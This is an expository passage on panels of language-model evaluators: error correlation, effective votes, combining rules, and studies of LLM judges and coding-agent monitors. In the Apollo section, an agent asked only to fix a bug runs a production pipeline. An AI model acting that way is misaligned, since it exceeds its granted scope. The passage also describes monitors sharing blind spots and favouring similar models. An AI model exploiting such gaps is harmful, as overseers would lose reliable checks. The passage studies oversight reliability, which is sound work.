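Shared failures are much harder to measure when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the tiny failure rates that life-critical software requires. AI evaluators err on at least several percent of outputs, so a few hundred labelled outputs are enough for a useful estimate of how often they fail together.

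### Counting effective votes

The usual measure of how strongly two evaluators' errors coincide is a correlation. Count each wrong verdict as 1 and each right one as 0. If the evaluators err at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and err together at rate $e_{12}$, the correlation of their errors is

$$\phi = \frac{e_{12} - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}.$$

This is (0.18 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.43, in the example with uneven difficulty. For the two *SciIntBench* evaluators described earlier, which were wrong together on at least 7% of cases, it is about 0.77 if the audit's error rates hold for the full set.

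The number of effective votes follows from the variance of an average. Suppose $k$ evaluators' errors each have variance $v$ and every pair has correlation $\bar\phi$. Then the variance of their average is

$$\frac{kv + k(k-1)\bar\phi v}{k^2} = \frac{v\,(1 + (k-1)\bar\phi)}{k}.$$

An average of $n$ independent evaluators has variance $v/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

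The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated people. As $k$ grows, the number of effective votes approaches a ceiling of $1/\bar\phi$.

| Mean error correlation | 3 evaluators | 5 evaluators | 9 evaluators | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
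| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The number of effective votes measures the noise in an average, but it doesn't determine how often a majority is right. The evaluators in the example with uneven difficulty have a correlation of 0.43, and their majority can't be right more than 80% of the time. Another group of evaluators, also 70% accurate, could all give the same verdict on a random 43% of outputs and err independently on the rest. They would have the same correlation and the same number of effective votes, but their majority's accuracy would approach 87% as the panel grew.

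### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied the formula to nine language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset. Each model classified the first sentence in a pair as implying the second, contradicting it or doing neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer served as the reference label.

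The nine models had error rates of 28% to 36%, and the mean correlation between their errors was 0.39. Because of this correlation, their nine votes are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31). The first five models provide 1.96 on average, so the other four add about a fifth of a vote.

Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if its members had made mistakes independently. The simulation drew each model's vote separately, using that model's own pattern of mistakes on items with low, medium or high human disagreement. It predicted an accuracy of about 94%, but the real panel reached 72.0%, barely above its best member's 71.8%.

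All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was wrong on 36.9% of the items where at least one model disagreed.

The result was similar on three other datasets. SNLI has the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains what happened between two observations, and in RewardBench, it is to choose the better of two chatbot responses.

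| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Choosing models from different companies made little difference on MNLI. The two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.44, as did the two Meta models, while pairs from different companies averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only the best model from each of the seven companies was worth 1.93 votes, slightly less than the average of 2.09 for panels of seven drawn from the nine models. On RewardBench, coming from the same company mattered somewhat more, adding about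 0.11 to the correlation.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 didn't help either, leaving the panel at 2.15 to 2.17 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced this to 1.94 votes and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. This may be because the models tend to reason their way to the same misreading.

Changing how the votes were combined also recovered little of the lost accuracy. Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each model's error pattern without reference labels, lowered it to 70.7%. Across the four datasets, these two rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent votes. A rule that accounted for the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but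 did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

### Whether the labels are to blame

These numbers depend on reference labels that are open to question. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, and at least 80% of the annotators chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, 36 came from the most ambiguous third and only five from the least ambiguous. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer on those 51 items, so the models' answers were not necessarily mistakes.

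The models may also have understood the question differently than people did. The prompt used the technical labels "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" instead of the plainer wording common in crowdsourcing, such as "definitely true". On half of the 51 items, the models saw a contradiction and most people did not. If the models use "contradiction" more broadly than the crowd does, they will all be marked wrong on the same items, however independently they work.

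Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared mistakes. On the 179 items with broad human agreement, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. The number was lowest on RewardBench, where the labels don't depend on a crowd's majority.

Even on RewardBench, however, a few wrong labels could account for much of the correlation. When a label is wrong, every evaluator that judges the output correctly is counted as making the same error. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and each evaluator truly errs on 5% of outputs, independently of the others. The measured correlation is then 0.33, and nine independent evaluators appear to be worth only 2.5 votes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 95.5% of the RewardBench labels, so it is possible that 3% of the labels are wrong. A low number of effective votes on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence of shared mistakes unless somebody has checked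 the labels on which the whole panel "failed".

The measure of difficulty is another weak point. Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy on MNLI, but the analysis sorted items into just three broad groups by how much people disagreed about them. With ten groups the share rose to 13.5%, and across the datasets at least 66% remained unexplained. Sentences that are easy for people can be hard for every language model, and this measure counts the resulting errors as dependence beyond difficulty. In the earlier example, uneven difficulty alone produced a correlation of 0.43, about what Kohli observed. So we can't tell from the data whether the models share some specific flaw or just find the same items hard. Either one lowers the panel's accuracy, as in the experiment with the 27 programs.

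A comparison with people suggests that the items account for some of the dependence but not all of it. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and calculated effective votes in the same way. The ten labels were worth 5.8 votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, a considerably smaller loss than the models had. The simulation drew the labels independently for each item, so the whole loss for the human labels came from some items being more contentious than others.

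Shared errors also clustered near a category boundary in *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well language models judge the plausibility of events. The hardest category contains events that almost fit, such as a hockey player catching a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field. Eleven combinations of model and settings judged 30 such sentences, and all 11 missed the same five. The errors of the six best combinations had a mean correlation of 0.49. A majority vote among those six was right on 48% of the sentences, while the best of them alone was right on 57%. But that difference amounts to fewer than three sentences, and human raters also disagreed most about this category.

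### Thirty-two newer judges

Several of Kohli's nine models are now old. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the measurement with 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The panel was worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. A different panel of 32 was worth 1.68 votes when judging whether online comments are toxic.

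The newer panel thus provided slightly fewer effective votes than Kohli's nine models, despite having more than three times as many. Solving the formula for the mean error correlation gives about 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48 on the three shared datasets, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 in Kohli's panel. At the higher correlations, nine of the newer models would provide only 1.8 to 2.0 effective votes. Part of the increase in correlation may come from including up to five models from one company, although common origin had little effect in Kohli's MNLI data.

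On MNLI, a majority of the five most accurate newer models matched the crowd's label on 73% of items, barely more than the 72% for Kohli's nine older models. On AlphaNLI, the newer models reached 94% and the older ones 89%. If the errors on MNLI mostly reflected a lack of ability, much stronger models should have made fewer of them. Many seem more likely to reflect lasting differences between how models and people use the three labels.

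### What the effective number counts

Li and colleagues argue that a panel's effective size depends on what the panel is for. Effective votes are based only on whether each verdict matches one reference label. Suppose 60% of people choose the first label for an item, 30% the second and 10% the third. A model that picks the second label and a model that picks the third both count as wrong, although they deviate from the human choices in different directions.

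If the goal is to reproduce the whole spread of human opinion, a natural measure is the squared distance between the panel's vote shares and people's. For the 60–30–10 item, one random person's label has an expected squared distance of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, and the average of $m$ people's labels has 0.54/$m$. A panel that splits 90–10–0 has a squared distance of 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14, so it does about as well as 0.54 / 0.14, or 3.9, random people. Across all items, the 32 models did as well as 2.3 random people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Even an unlimited number of further models like the first 32 would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

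A third measure captures how varied the models' deviations are. It replaces the mean correlation in the formula with the mean squared correlation, which is usually much smaller. If every pair of evaluators has a correlation of 0.4, 32 evaluators are equivalent to 2.4 independent ones under the original formula and 5.4 under this one. Li and colleagues applied this measure to deviations from the full spread of human labels and found that the 32 models were as varied as 4.2 to 6.5 random people.

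Variety of this kind doesn't guarantee a more accurate average. Squaring discards the sign of each correlation, so the measure can't distinguish deviations that cancel from deviations that add up. It also ignores the size of each member's deviations. Li and colleagues constructed a panel of four in which the variety rises from 2 to 2.3 while the squared error of the average rises from 0.25 to 0.31. A developer who wants correct pass-or-fail verdicts should check directly for shared errors and treat a high variety score as at most a hint.

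### Why better models may share more mistakes

The higher correlations among newer models are consistent with an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, which measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% from guessing. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

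This describes which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, while the error correlation above describes how often they are wrong together. With yes-or-no verdicts, two wrong evaluators always agree, so only the error correlation matters. With several options, the right answer can still get the most votes if the wrong votes are scattered, but it can lose if they converge on one option.

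Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a refined version of error consistency. Their version uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Because of this trend, they see a risk that AI systems overseeing other AI systems will share their blind spots.

Part of the trend has a less worrying explanation. As models improve, they stop making idiosyncratic mistakes on easy questions, so their remaining mistakes are on trick questions and questions with wrong reference answers. In the earlier example, 3% of labels are wrong and the evaluators' true errors are independent. The measured correlation is 0.06 if each evaluator errs on 20% of outputs, and it rises to 0.33 if each improves to 5%, although their true errors are still independent. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct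 than others, which would make accurate models more likely to choose them.

An evaluator can also share mistakes with the system it checks. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from other models without access to the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjustment for the graded models' accuracy. A panel whose members all resemble the system they check would probably be lenient in the same way.

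### Choosing members whose mistakes differ

The formula for effective votes implies that lowering the correlation helps more than adding members. Halving Kohli's mean correlation from 0.39 to about 0.20 would raise the effective votes of nine models from 2.2 to 3.5, a level that no number of additional models could reach at the original correlation.

Giving the same models a different prompt seems to be a poor way to reduce the correlation between their errors. Li and colleagues reordered the answer options for one model at a time and compared its verdicts with those of the other models. In 86 of 91 comparisons, the model's verdicts tracked the rest of the panel more closely than they would have if the same share of them had changed at random.

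Changing which models were on the panel worked better. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and considered every way of replacing one or two of them. On all four datasets and for both panel sizes, at least one replacement raised both accuracy and variety. When they chose the most varied panel that was also more accurate than the original, variety rose by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1–1.1 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 0.7–2.7 points when they chose for accuracy alone.

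Choosing panels for variety replaced models ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The replaced models largely duplicated each other's verdicts, so a weaker model with different mistakes contributed more. A team that picks its panel from the top of a leaderboard would miss these combinations.

The accuracy gains are probably overstated, because Li and colleagues picked each panel from thousands of candidates and measured it on the same 1,000 items they had used to pick it. A gain of 0.1 points amounts to one item, and some of several thousand panels would beat the original by chance. The gains in variety are much larger relative to the noise and more likely to carry over to new items, but they don't by themselves make the verdicts more accurate.

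## Does a panel beat its best member?

As noted earlier, a majority vote of three independent evaluators, one with 90% accuracy and two with 60%, is right 79.2% of the time. Whether this is an improvement depends on the alternative:

- The average member is right 70% of the time, so the panel gains 9.2 points over it.
- The best member, known in hindsight, is right 90% of the time, so the panel loses 10.8 points.
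- The member that a team would have picked beforehand could be any of the three. A team with a 64% chance of picking the strong one would do as well on average as the panel. With a lower chance, it should prefer the panel.
- A stronger evaluator from outside the panel may cost no more than the three members together. If it is right 85% of the time, the panel loses to it by 5.8 points.

Beating the average member is a weak achievement, because a team that has tested its evaluators can use the best one and save the cost of running the rest. A panel that averages scores is guaranteed to have an absolute error no larger than its members' average absolute error. This is because the error of the average score is the average of the members' errors, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Majority votes have no such guarantee, as the earlier example of voters with 40% accuracy shows.

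Picking the best evaluator is easy in this example, because 50 labelled outputs would almost always be enough to identify the one that is right 90% of the time. Telling an evaluator with 82% accuracy from one with 80% is much harder, but then a wrong choice lowers accuracy by only two points.

### How much weaker the other members can be

In a panel of three, the majority differs from the best member only when the other two both disagree with it. In the example, they correct the strong evaluator on 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6% of outputs and wrongly overrule it on 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4%, which results in the net loss of 10.8 points.

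If the best member has accuracy $B$, the others have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, and all errors are independent, the panel beats its best member when

$$\frac{a_1}{1-a_1} \cdot \frac{a_2}{1-a_2} > \frac{B}{1-B}.$$

If three evaluators err independently, their majority vote beats the best one only when the other two's odds of being right multiply to more than the best one's odds. The strong evaluator's odds are 9 to 1, or 90% accuracy, while the weak ones' odds of 1.5 to 1 multiply to only 2.25. Two equally accurate partners would each need odds of more than 3 to 1, or an accuracy above 75%. With partners at 80%, the majority would be right 92.8% of the time.

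Shared errors usually raise the accuracy that the other two members of a three-member panel need for the majority vote to beat the best member. If the best member is 90% accurate and the other two always give the same verdict, their verdict is always the majority, so they must be more than 90% accurate for the panel to do better.

### Three small models against GPT-4

Later studies of model panels usually cite *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) as their starting point. Verga and colleagues used a panel of three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. They compared it mainly with GPT-4, which was not on the panel and was then the usual judge. In one experiment, the evaluators used a reference answer to decide whether a model had answered a question correctly. The table shows their agreement with human annotators (Cohen's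 kappa).

| Question set | Average member | Best member | Panel | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 | 0.627 |
| TriviaQA | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.841 |
| HotpotQA | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.830 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets at between a seventh and an eighth of the price. It was slightly ahead of its own best member on two sets and slightly behind on the third, but the published results include no margins of error for these differences. The panel did better at ranking chatbots. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on users' comparisons of chatbots, while the correlation was 0.883 for its best members and 0.817 for GPT-4.

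GPT-4 was easy to beat on Natural Questions because the prompt suited it badly. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was relying on its own knowledge instead of just comparing the answer with the reference. An instruction not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed almost three quarters of the gap to the panel.

Pooling also reduced the members' tendency to be too generous to their own answers, an advantage that kappa doesn't capture. When Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge assigned to various models with the accuracy humans assigned, the differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. The smaller spread matters to anyone comparing several systems.

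The study's main comparison was with GPT-4, and its results also list each member separately, so *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* isn't quite accurate in describing it as a comparison with the average judge.

### Averaging across providers

The best recent evidence for panels comes from Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). Apollo inserted failures such as leaked passwords and unauthorized deletions into real sessions of AI coding agents. Sixteen models then rated the severity of the failure in each of 2,904 transcripts on a scale of 1 to 10.

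Averaging the scores of different models consistently beat averaging repeated calls to one model. For most models, repetition barely reduced the average error. Different models have partly opposite biases, which can cancel when their scores are averaged. For example, Claude models often identified a violation but gave it a low score, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 tended to score the same transcripts higher.

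In one transcript, an agent that was only supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline. The reference score was 8, and GPT-5.5 gave it a 7, Gemini 3.1 Pro a 6 and Claude Opus 4.8 a 5. In another, an agent saved an access token that is public by design. The reference score was 2, and the same models gave 7, 1 and 3. GPT-5.5 was the closest in the first case and the furthest off in the second. The average of the three scores was off by 2 points in the first case and 1.7 in the second, while the best model in each case was off by 1. Averaging therefore didn't beat the best model in either case, but it avoided GPT-5.5's five-point error.

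Over the whole dataset, the best panels slightly beat their best members. Opus 4.8 alone had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores. Adding GPT-5.5 raised this to 0.91, and then adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. The lowest average error was 0.90 points for a single model, 0.85 for a pair and 0.82 for a trio. Apollo picked these panels from all possible combinations (sixteen models form 560 trios) using the same transcripts it evaluated them on, so it describes the gains as an upper bound. Grading a transcript cost $0.42 with Opus 4.8 and $0.89 with the trio with the highest correlation.

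The reference scores are the main weakness of the study. They came from a pipeline in which several models scored and reviewed each transcript, knowing which failure had been inserted. Apollo's staff agreed with the scores in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand, but an average over several models may resemble these scores for reasons other than accuracy. Apollo also presents the study among its products, so it may have a commercial interest in the findings.

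### Panels tested against human labels

Panels look worse in a similar test with human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used nine datasets, ranging from chemistry answers to essays by language learners. The panel consisted of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Its verdict was the median of the levels the three models chose, or the majority vote on yes-or-no criteria.

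The panel never beat the most accurate individual evaluator. It tied on one dataset and trailed on the other eight by 0.2 to 12.8 points. Three of those deficits were too large to be explained by chance. Rao and Callison-Burch picked the best evaluator in hindsight, which gives it an advantage over the panel, and on the chemistry answers the best evaluator was a classifier that wasn't on the panel. But Gemini was the best on seven of the nine datasets, so a team that had tested the models on a few of them would probably have picked it for the others too.

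The panel fell furthest below its best member on the learner essays, where the members' abilities differed most. Gemini matched the human-assigned level on 30% of ratings, and the other two models did so on about 15%. The panel's median matched on 17%, because the two weaker models usually outvoted Gemini. Perplexity's Decider, a specialized model that returns probabilities instead of text, reached 51% on these essays with one way of asking the questions. The cheapest of the three panel members cost 32 times as much as Decider to run over the nine datasets.

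A specialized evaluator also beat the panel in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses. A majority vote of eight models had accuracy figures of 47.9% and 50.4%, almost the same as the best single model's 48.1% and 50.3%. Qwen3-8B, a small model, reached 50.5% and 55.8% after training on human preferences.

A panel beat its best member in *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models grading German law exams. The panel's grade was the median of the grades from three large open models. With a sample solution and a grading rubric in the prompt, the panel's weighted kappa against the expert grades was 0.881 in public law, compared with 0.790 for its best member. In criminal law, the figures were 0.467 and 0.453.

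The difference between the two subjects fits the rule about unequal members. The four best open models scored between 0.785 and 0.790 in public law, but they ranged from 0.28 to 0.45 in criminal law. The large gain in public law is quite uncertain because there were only 16 exams. A panel of smaller models gained 0.15 in criminal law, but only when Al Zubaer and colleagues took the lowest of the three grades. This may have worked mainly by correcting the members' leniency. GPT-5 alone scored higher than either panel in both subjects, with 0.911 in public law and 0.599 in criminal law.

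### Counting every panel of three

The studies so far tested one or a few panels, or reported the best of many. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tested every possible panel of three from a pool of models. The models answered questions rather than judging outputs, but a majority vote works the same way in both cases. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which has exam questions with up to ten options; TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions; and MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several documents.

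| Questions | Models | Panels of three | Average gain over the best member | Panels that beat the best member | Same, with the best member picked on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 30 | 4,060 | −3.7 points | 9.95% | 16.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 22 | 1,540 | −2.7 points | 4.68% | 12.8% |
| MuSiQue | 20 | 1,140 | −7.1 points | 0.61% | 3.4% |

For the last column, Donghwan Kim chose the best member on a random half of the items and compared it with the panel on the other half. The panels win more often here because the member that did best on one half isn't always the best on the other. This comparison is also fairer, since a real team has to choose an evaluator before it sees the results.

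Every panel could have beaten its best member, because on at least one item that member was wrong and another was right. But the two other members wrongly overruled the best one about three times as often as they corrected it. On MMLU-Pro, they corrected it on about 2% of items and wrongly overruled it on about 6%.

The percentages above describe trios picked without regard to the models' accuracy. That accuracy ranged from 49% to 85% on MMLU-Pro, so a typical trio combined strong and weak members, and nobody would deliberately assemble most of these panels. The percentages would probably be higher for models of similar strength.

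### An exact formula for the gain

Donghwan Kim uses an identity that gives the exact gain of a panel of three, whether or not its members' errors are independent:

$$\text{gain} = 1 - B - 3D + 2F.$$

Here $B$ is the best member's accuracy, $D$ is the share of items that both members of a pair get wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and $F$ is the share that all three members get wrong. The majority is wrong whenever at least two members are. Adding the shares for the three pairs gives $3D$, which counts an item once if exactly two members are wrong and three times if all three are. Subtracting $2F$ removes the extra counts, so the majority is wrong on $3D - 2F$ of items and right on $1 - 3D + 2F$.

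In the opening example, the strong evaluator shares errors with each weak one on 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of outputs, and the weak ones share errors with each other on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. So $3D$ is 0.24, and $F$ is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.016. The gain is 1 − 0.9 − 0.24 + 0.032 = −0.108, as before. The two weak evaluators account for two thirds of the shared errors, and the strong one can't prevent them.

### Why diversity scores mostly measure weakness

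People often choose panel members by how differently they behave. Two common scores are disagreement, the share of items on which exactly one of two models is right, and what Donghwan Kim calls strict diversity, the share on which at least one is wrong. Both tend to be higher for weak models. Two independent evaluators with 90% accuracy have a disagreement of 18% and a strict diversity of 19%. For two with 60% accuracy, the values are 48% and 64%, so a team that maximized either score would choose the less accurate pair.

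For strict diversity, most of this follows from arithmetic. Adding the error rates of two models counts their shared errors twice, so

$$\text{strict diversity} = 2\,(1 - \text{mean accuracy}) - D.$$

In the three sets of panels, ranking panels by strict diversity was almost the same as ranking them by their members' mean error rate (one minus mean accuracy), with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Panels with more disagreement also tended to have lower gains, with rank correlations of −0.59 to −0.69.

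After adjusting for the best member's accuracy and the mean accuracy, panels whose members disagreed more tended to gain more on MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA but not on MuSiQue. Panels with more shared errors tended to gain less on all three, although the MuSiQue result was too uncertain to rely on. The identity partly guarantees this negative association, because $D$ enters it with a minus sign. On held-out items, none of the diversity scores noticeably improved predictions of the gain that already used all three members' accuracies. A team should therefore shortlist evaluators by accuracy and use shared errors only to choose among similarly accurate ones.

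### Outputs that every member gets wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, starts from a limit on rules that pick one of the members' answers. Such a rule is wrong whenever every member is wrong, so if that happens on a share $\beta$ of items, the rule's accuracy is at most $1 - \beta$. The limit applies to majority votes and medians of three, but not to averages, which can produce an answer that no member gave, as when a 6 and an 8 average to 7.

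Chen measured $\beta$ for large pools of models that answered questions with checkable answers. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems from MATH-500 (5.2%), all 67 models failed. The best model solved 83.6%, so choosing perfectly among the models' answers could add at most 11.2 percentage points. On 130 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond, at least one of the 52 models got each question right. In a separate test, Chen removed the answer options from 79 GPQA-Diamond questions, and all the models failed the same 10. With only a few options, some model in a large pool is likely to guess correctly.

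Pass-or-fail verdicts are even more likely to be right by luck, so a high limit is a poor predictor of how good a panel's verdicts will be. For the *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* panel on MNLI, the limit was 94.9%, but the majority was right on only 72.0% of items.

Chen also proves that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine $\beta$. Suppose three evaluators each err on 20% of outputs and every pair errs together on 6%. If every pair shares the same 6%, all three evaluators are wrong on those outputs, so the limit is 94%, and the majority reaches it. If each pair shares a different 6%, the three are never all wrong and the limit is 100%, but the majority is right on only 82% of outputs. The evaluators' accuracies, error correlations and effective votes are identical in both cases. A low limit can even be a good sign for a majority vote, because it may mean that the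 shared errors are concentrated on a few outputs.

### Which results conflict

Chen's own experiments show how easily one can get opposite results from similar models. Across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote did worse than the best member by an average of 2 points on easier questions and 10 on harder ones. But when Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points on the harder questions. The first result is about mixed-ability panels and the second about using the same number of calls on similarly good models, so they are compatible. (On MATH-500, the second advantage was only 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.)

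The findings of Verga and colleagues are also mostly compatible with those of the critics of panels, because they compared panels with different things. A panel of small models can beat an expensive judge that was given an unsuitable prompt and still be no better than its own best member. Li and colleagues compared their improved panels with another panel, so we can't tell from their results whether either beats the best single evaluator.

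A cheap panel can't always replace an expensive one. In *AsymmetryZero* (2026), panels of five compact models cost about 97% less than panels of five frontier models, but the two kinds of panel differed in their decisions on individual criteria.

Apollo found small gains from panels, while Rao and Callison-Burch found none. This difference is harder to explain because both studies had recent models from several companies grade outputs on a scale, and both compared panels with the member that turned out to be best. Part of the difference may be that Apollo reported the best of hundreds of panels, while Rao and Callison-Burch tested a fixed one. The scoring may also have contributed, since Apollo averaged scores and gave credit for being close, while Rao and Callison-Burch took medians and counted only exact matches.

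The labels may matter more than either. On most of the graded datasets, all three of Rao and Callison-Burch's panel members gave lower ratings than people did, and combining their ratings can't remove a bias they share. If the models in Apollo's labelling pipeline share biases with the models Apollo tested, those biases would not show up as errors. Having people label a few hundred of Apollo's transcripts independently would show how much of the gain remains.

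## How verdicts are combined

The same verdicts can lead to different decisions depending on how they are combined. Suppose three evaluators each miss 20% of bad outputs and wrongly flag 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent. A developer could reject an output when any evaluator flags it, when a majority do, or only when all three do.

If one objection is enough to reject an output, a bad output passes only when all three evaluators miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But the panel also rejects every good output that at least one evaluator wrongly flags, or 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of them. A majority vote is wrong only when two or three evaluators err, so the panel misses 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of bad outputs and rejects 2.8% of good ones. If rejection has to be unanimous, misses rise to 48.8% and false alarms fall to 0.1%. Only the majority vote lowers both error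 rates compared with a single evaluator, but another rule may be better if one kind of error does much more harm than the other.

Shared errors change these figures. Suppose all three evaluators miss the same 10% of bad outputs, perhaps because the fault is in a file that none of them reads, and all three object to the same 5% of good outputs. On the remaining outputs they err independently, just often enough that each evaluator still misses 20% of bad outputs and objects to 10% of good ones overall.

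| Panel rejects if | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, some shared | False alarms, some shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any evaluator objects | 0.8% | 27.1% | 10.1% | 19.2% |
| A majority objects | 10.4% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 5.8% |
| All three object | 48.8% | 0.1% | 36.8% | 5.0% |

Rejecting an output when any evaluator objects loses most of its advantage in this example, because adding evaluators doesn't help with faults that they all miss. The error correlations are 0.44 for misses and 0.47 for false alarms, close to the average of 0.44 that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports between nine models on RewardBench. With correlations this high, a developer who multiplied the three miss rates would underestimate the panel's miss rate by a factor of more than 12.

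### Weighting votes by accuracy

A majority vote gives every evaluator the same weight, which makes sense only if they are about equally accurate. If their errors are independent and their error rates are known, Bayes' rule gives the best possible weights. Each evaluator in the example rejects 80% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones, so a rejection multiplies the odds that the output is bad by 8. An acceptance divides those odds by 4.5, because evaluators accept 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones.

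Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give the general form. If a share $\pi$ of outputs is bad, evaluator $j$ has miss rate $m_j$ and false-alarm rate $f_j$, and $r_j$ is 1 for a rejection and 0 for an acceptance, the log-odds that the output is bad are

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_j \left[ r_j \log\frac{1-m_j}{f_j} + (1-r_j)\log\frac{m_j}{1-f_j} \right].$$

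The first term, the odds that an output is bad before any votes are counted, has a large effect on the result. If 10% of outputs are bad, those odds are 1 to 9, and two rejections and one acceptance raise the probability that the output is bad to 61%. If only 1% are bad, the same votes raise it to 13%, so most outputs that the panel rejects by two votes to one are good.

When good and bad outputs are equally common and an evaluator is right with probability $p$ on both, its vote has weight $\log(p/(1-p))$. In the earlier panel with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the weights are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The panel's verdict therefore always matches the strong evaluator's, which raises the panel's accuracy from 79.2% to 90%, the same as using that evaluator alone. With three evaluators, weights like these always produce either an ordinary majority vote or the verdict of one member. Weighting can help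 more in larger panels. An evaluator that is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight, so its vote counts in reverse and is as useful as that of an evaluator with 70% accuracy.

### Means, medians and faulty scores

When evaluators give scores, the combining rule also determines how much one outlier can change the result. Suppose two evaluators give an answer 7 and 8, and the software can't parse the third evaluator's reply and records a 0. The mean is 5 and the median is 7. The mean works best when errors scatter evenly around the right score, while the median limits the influence of any single evaluator. A trimmed mean drops the most extreme scores and averages the rest, but the developer has to guess how many scores are faulty.

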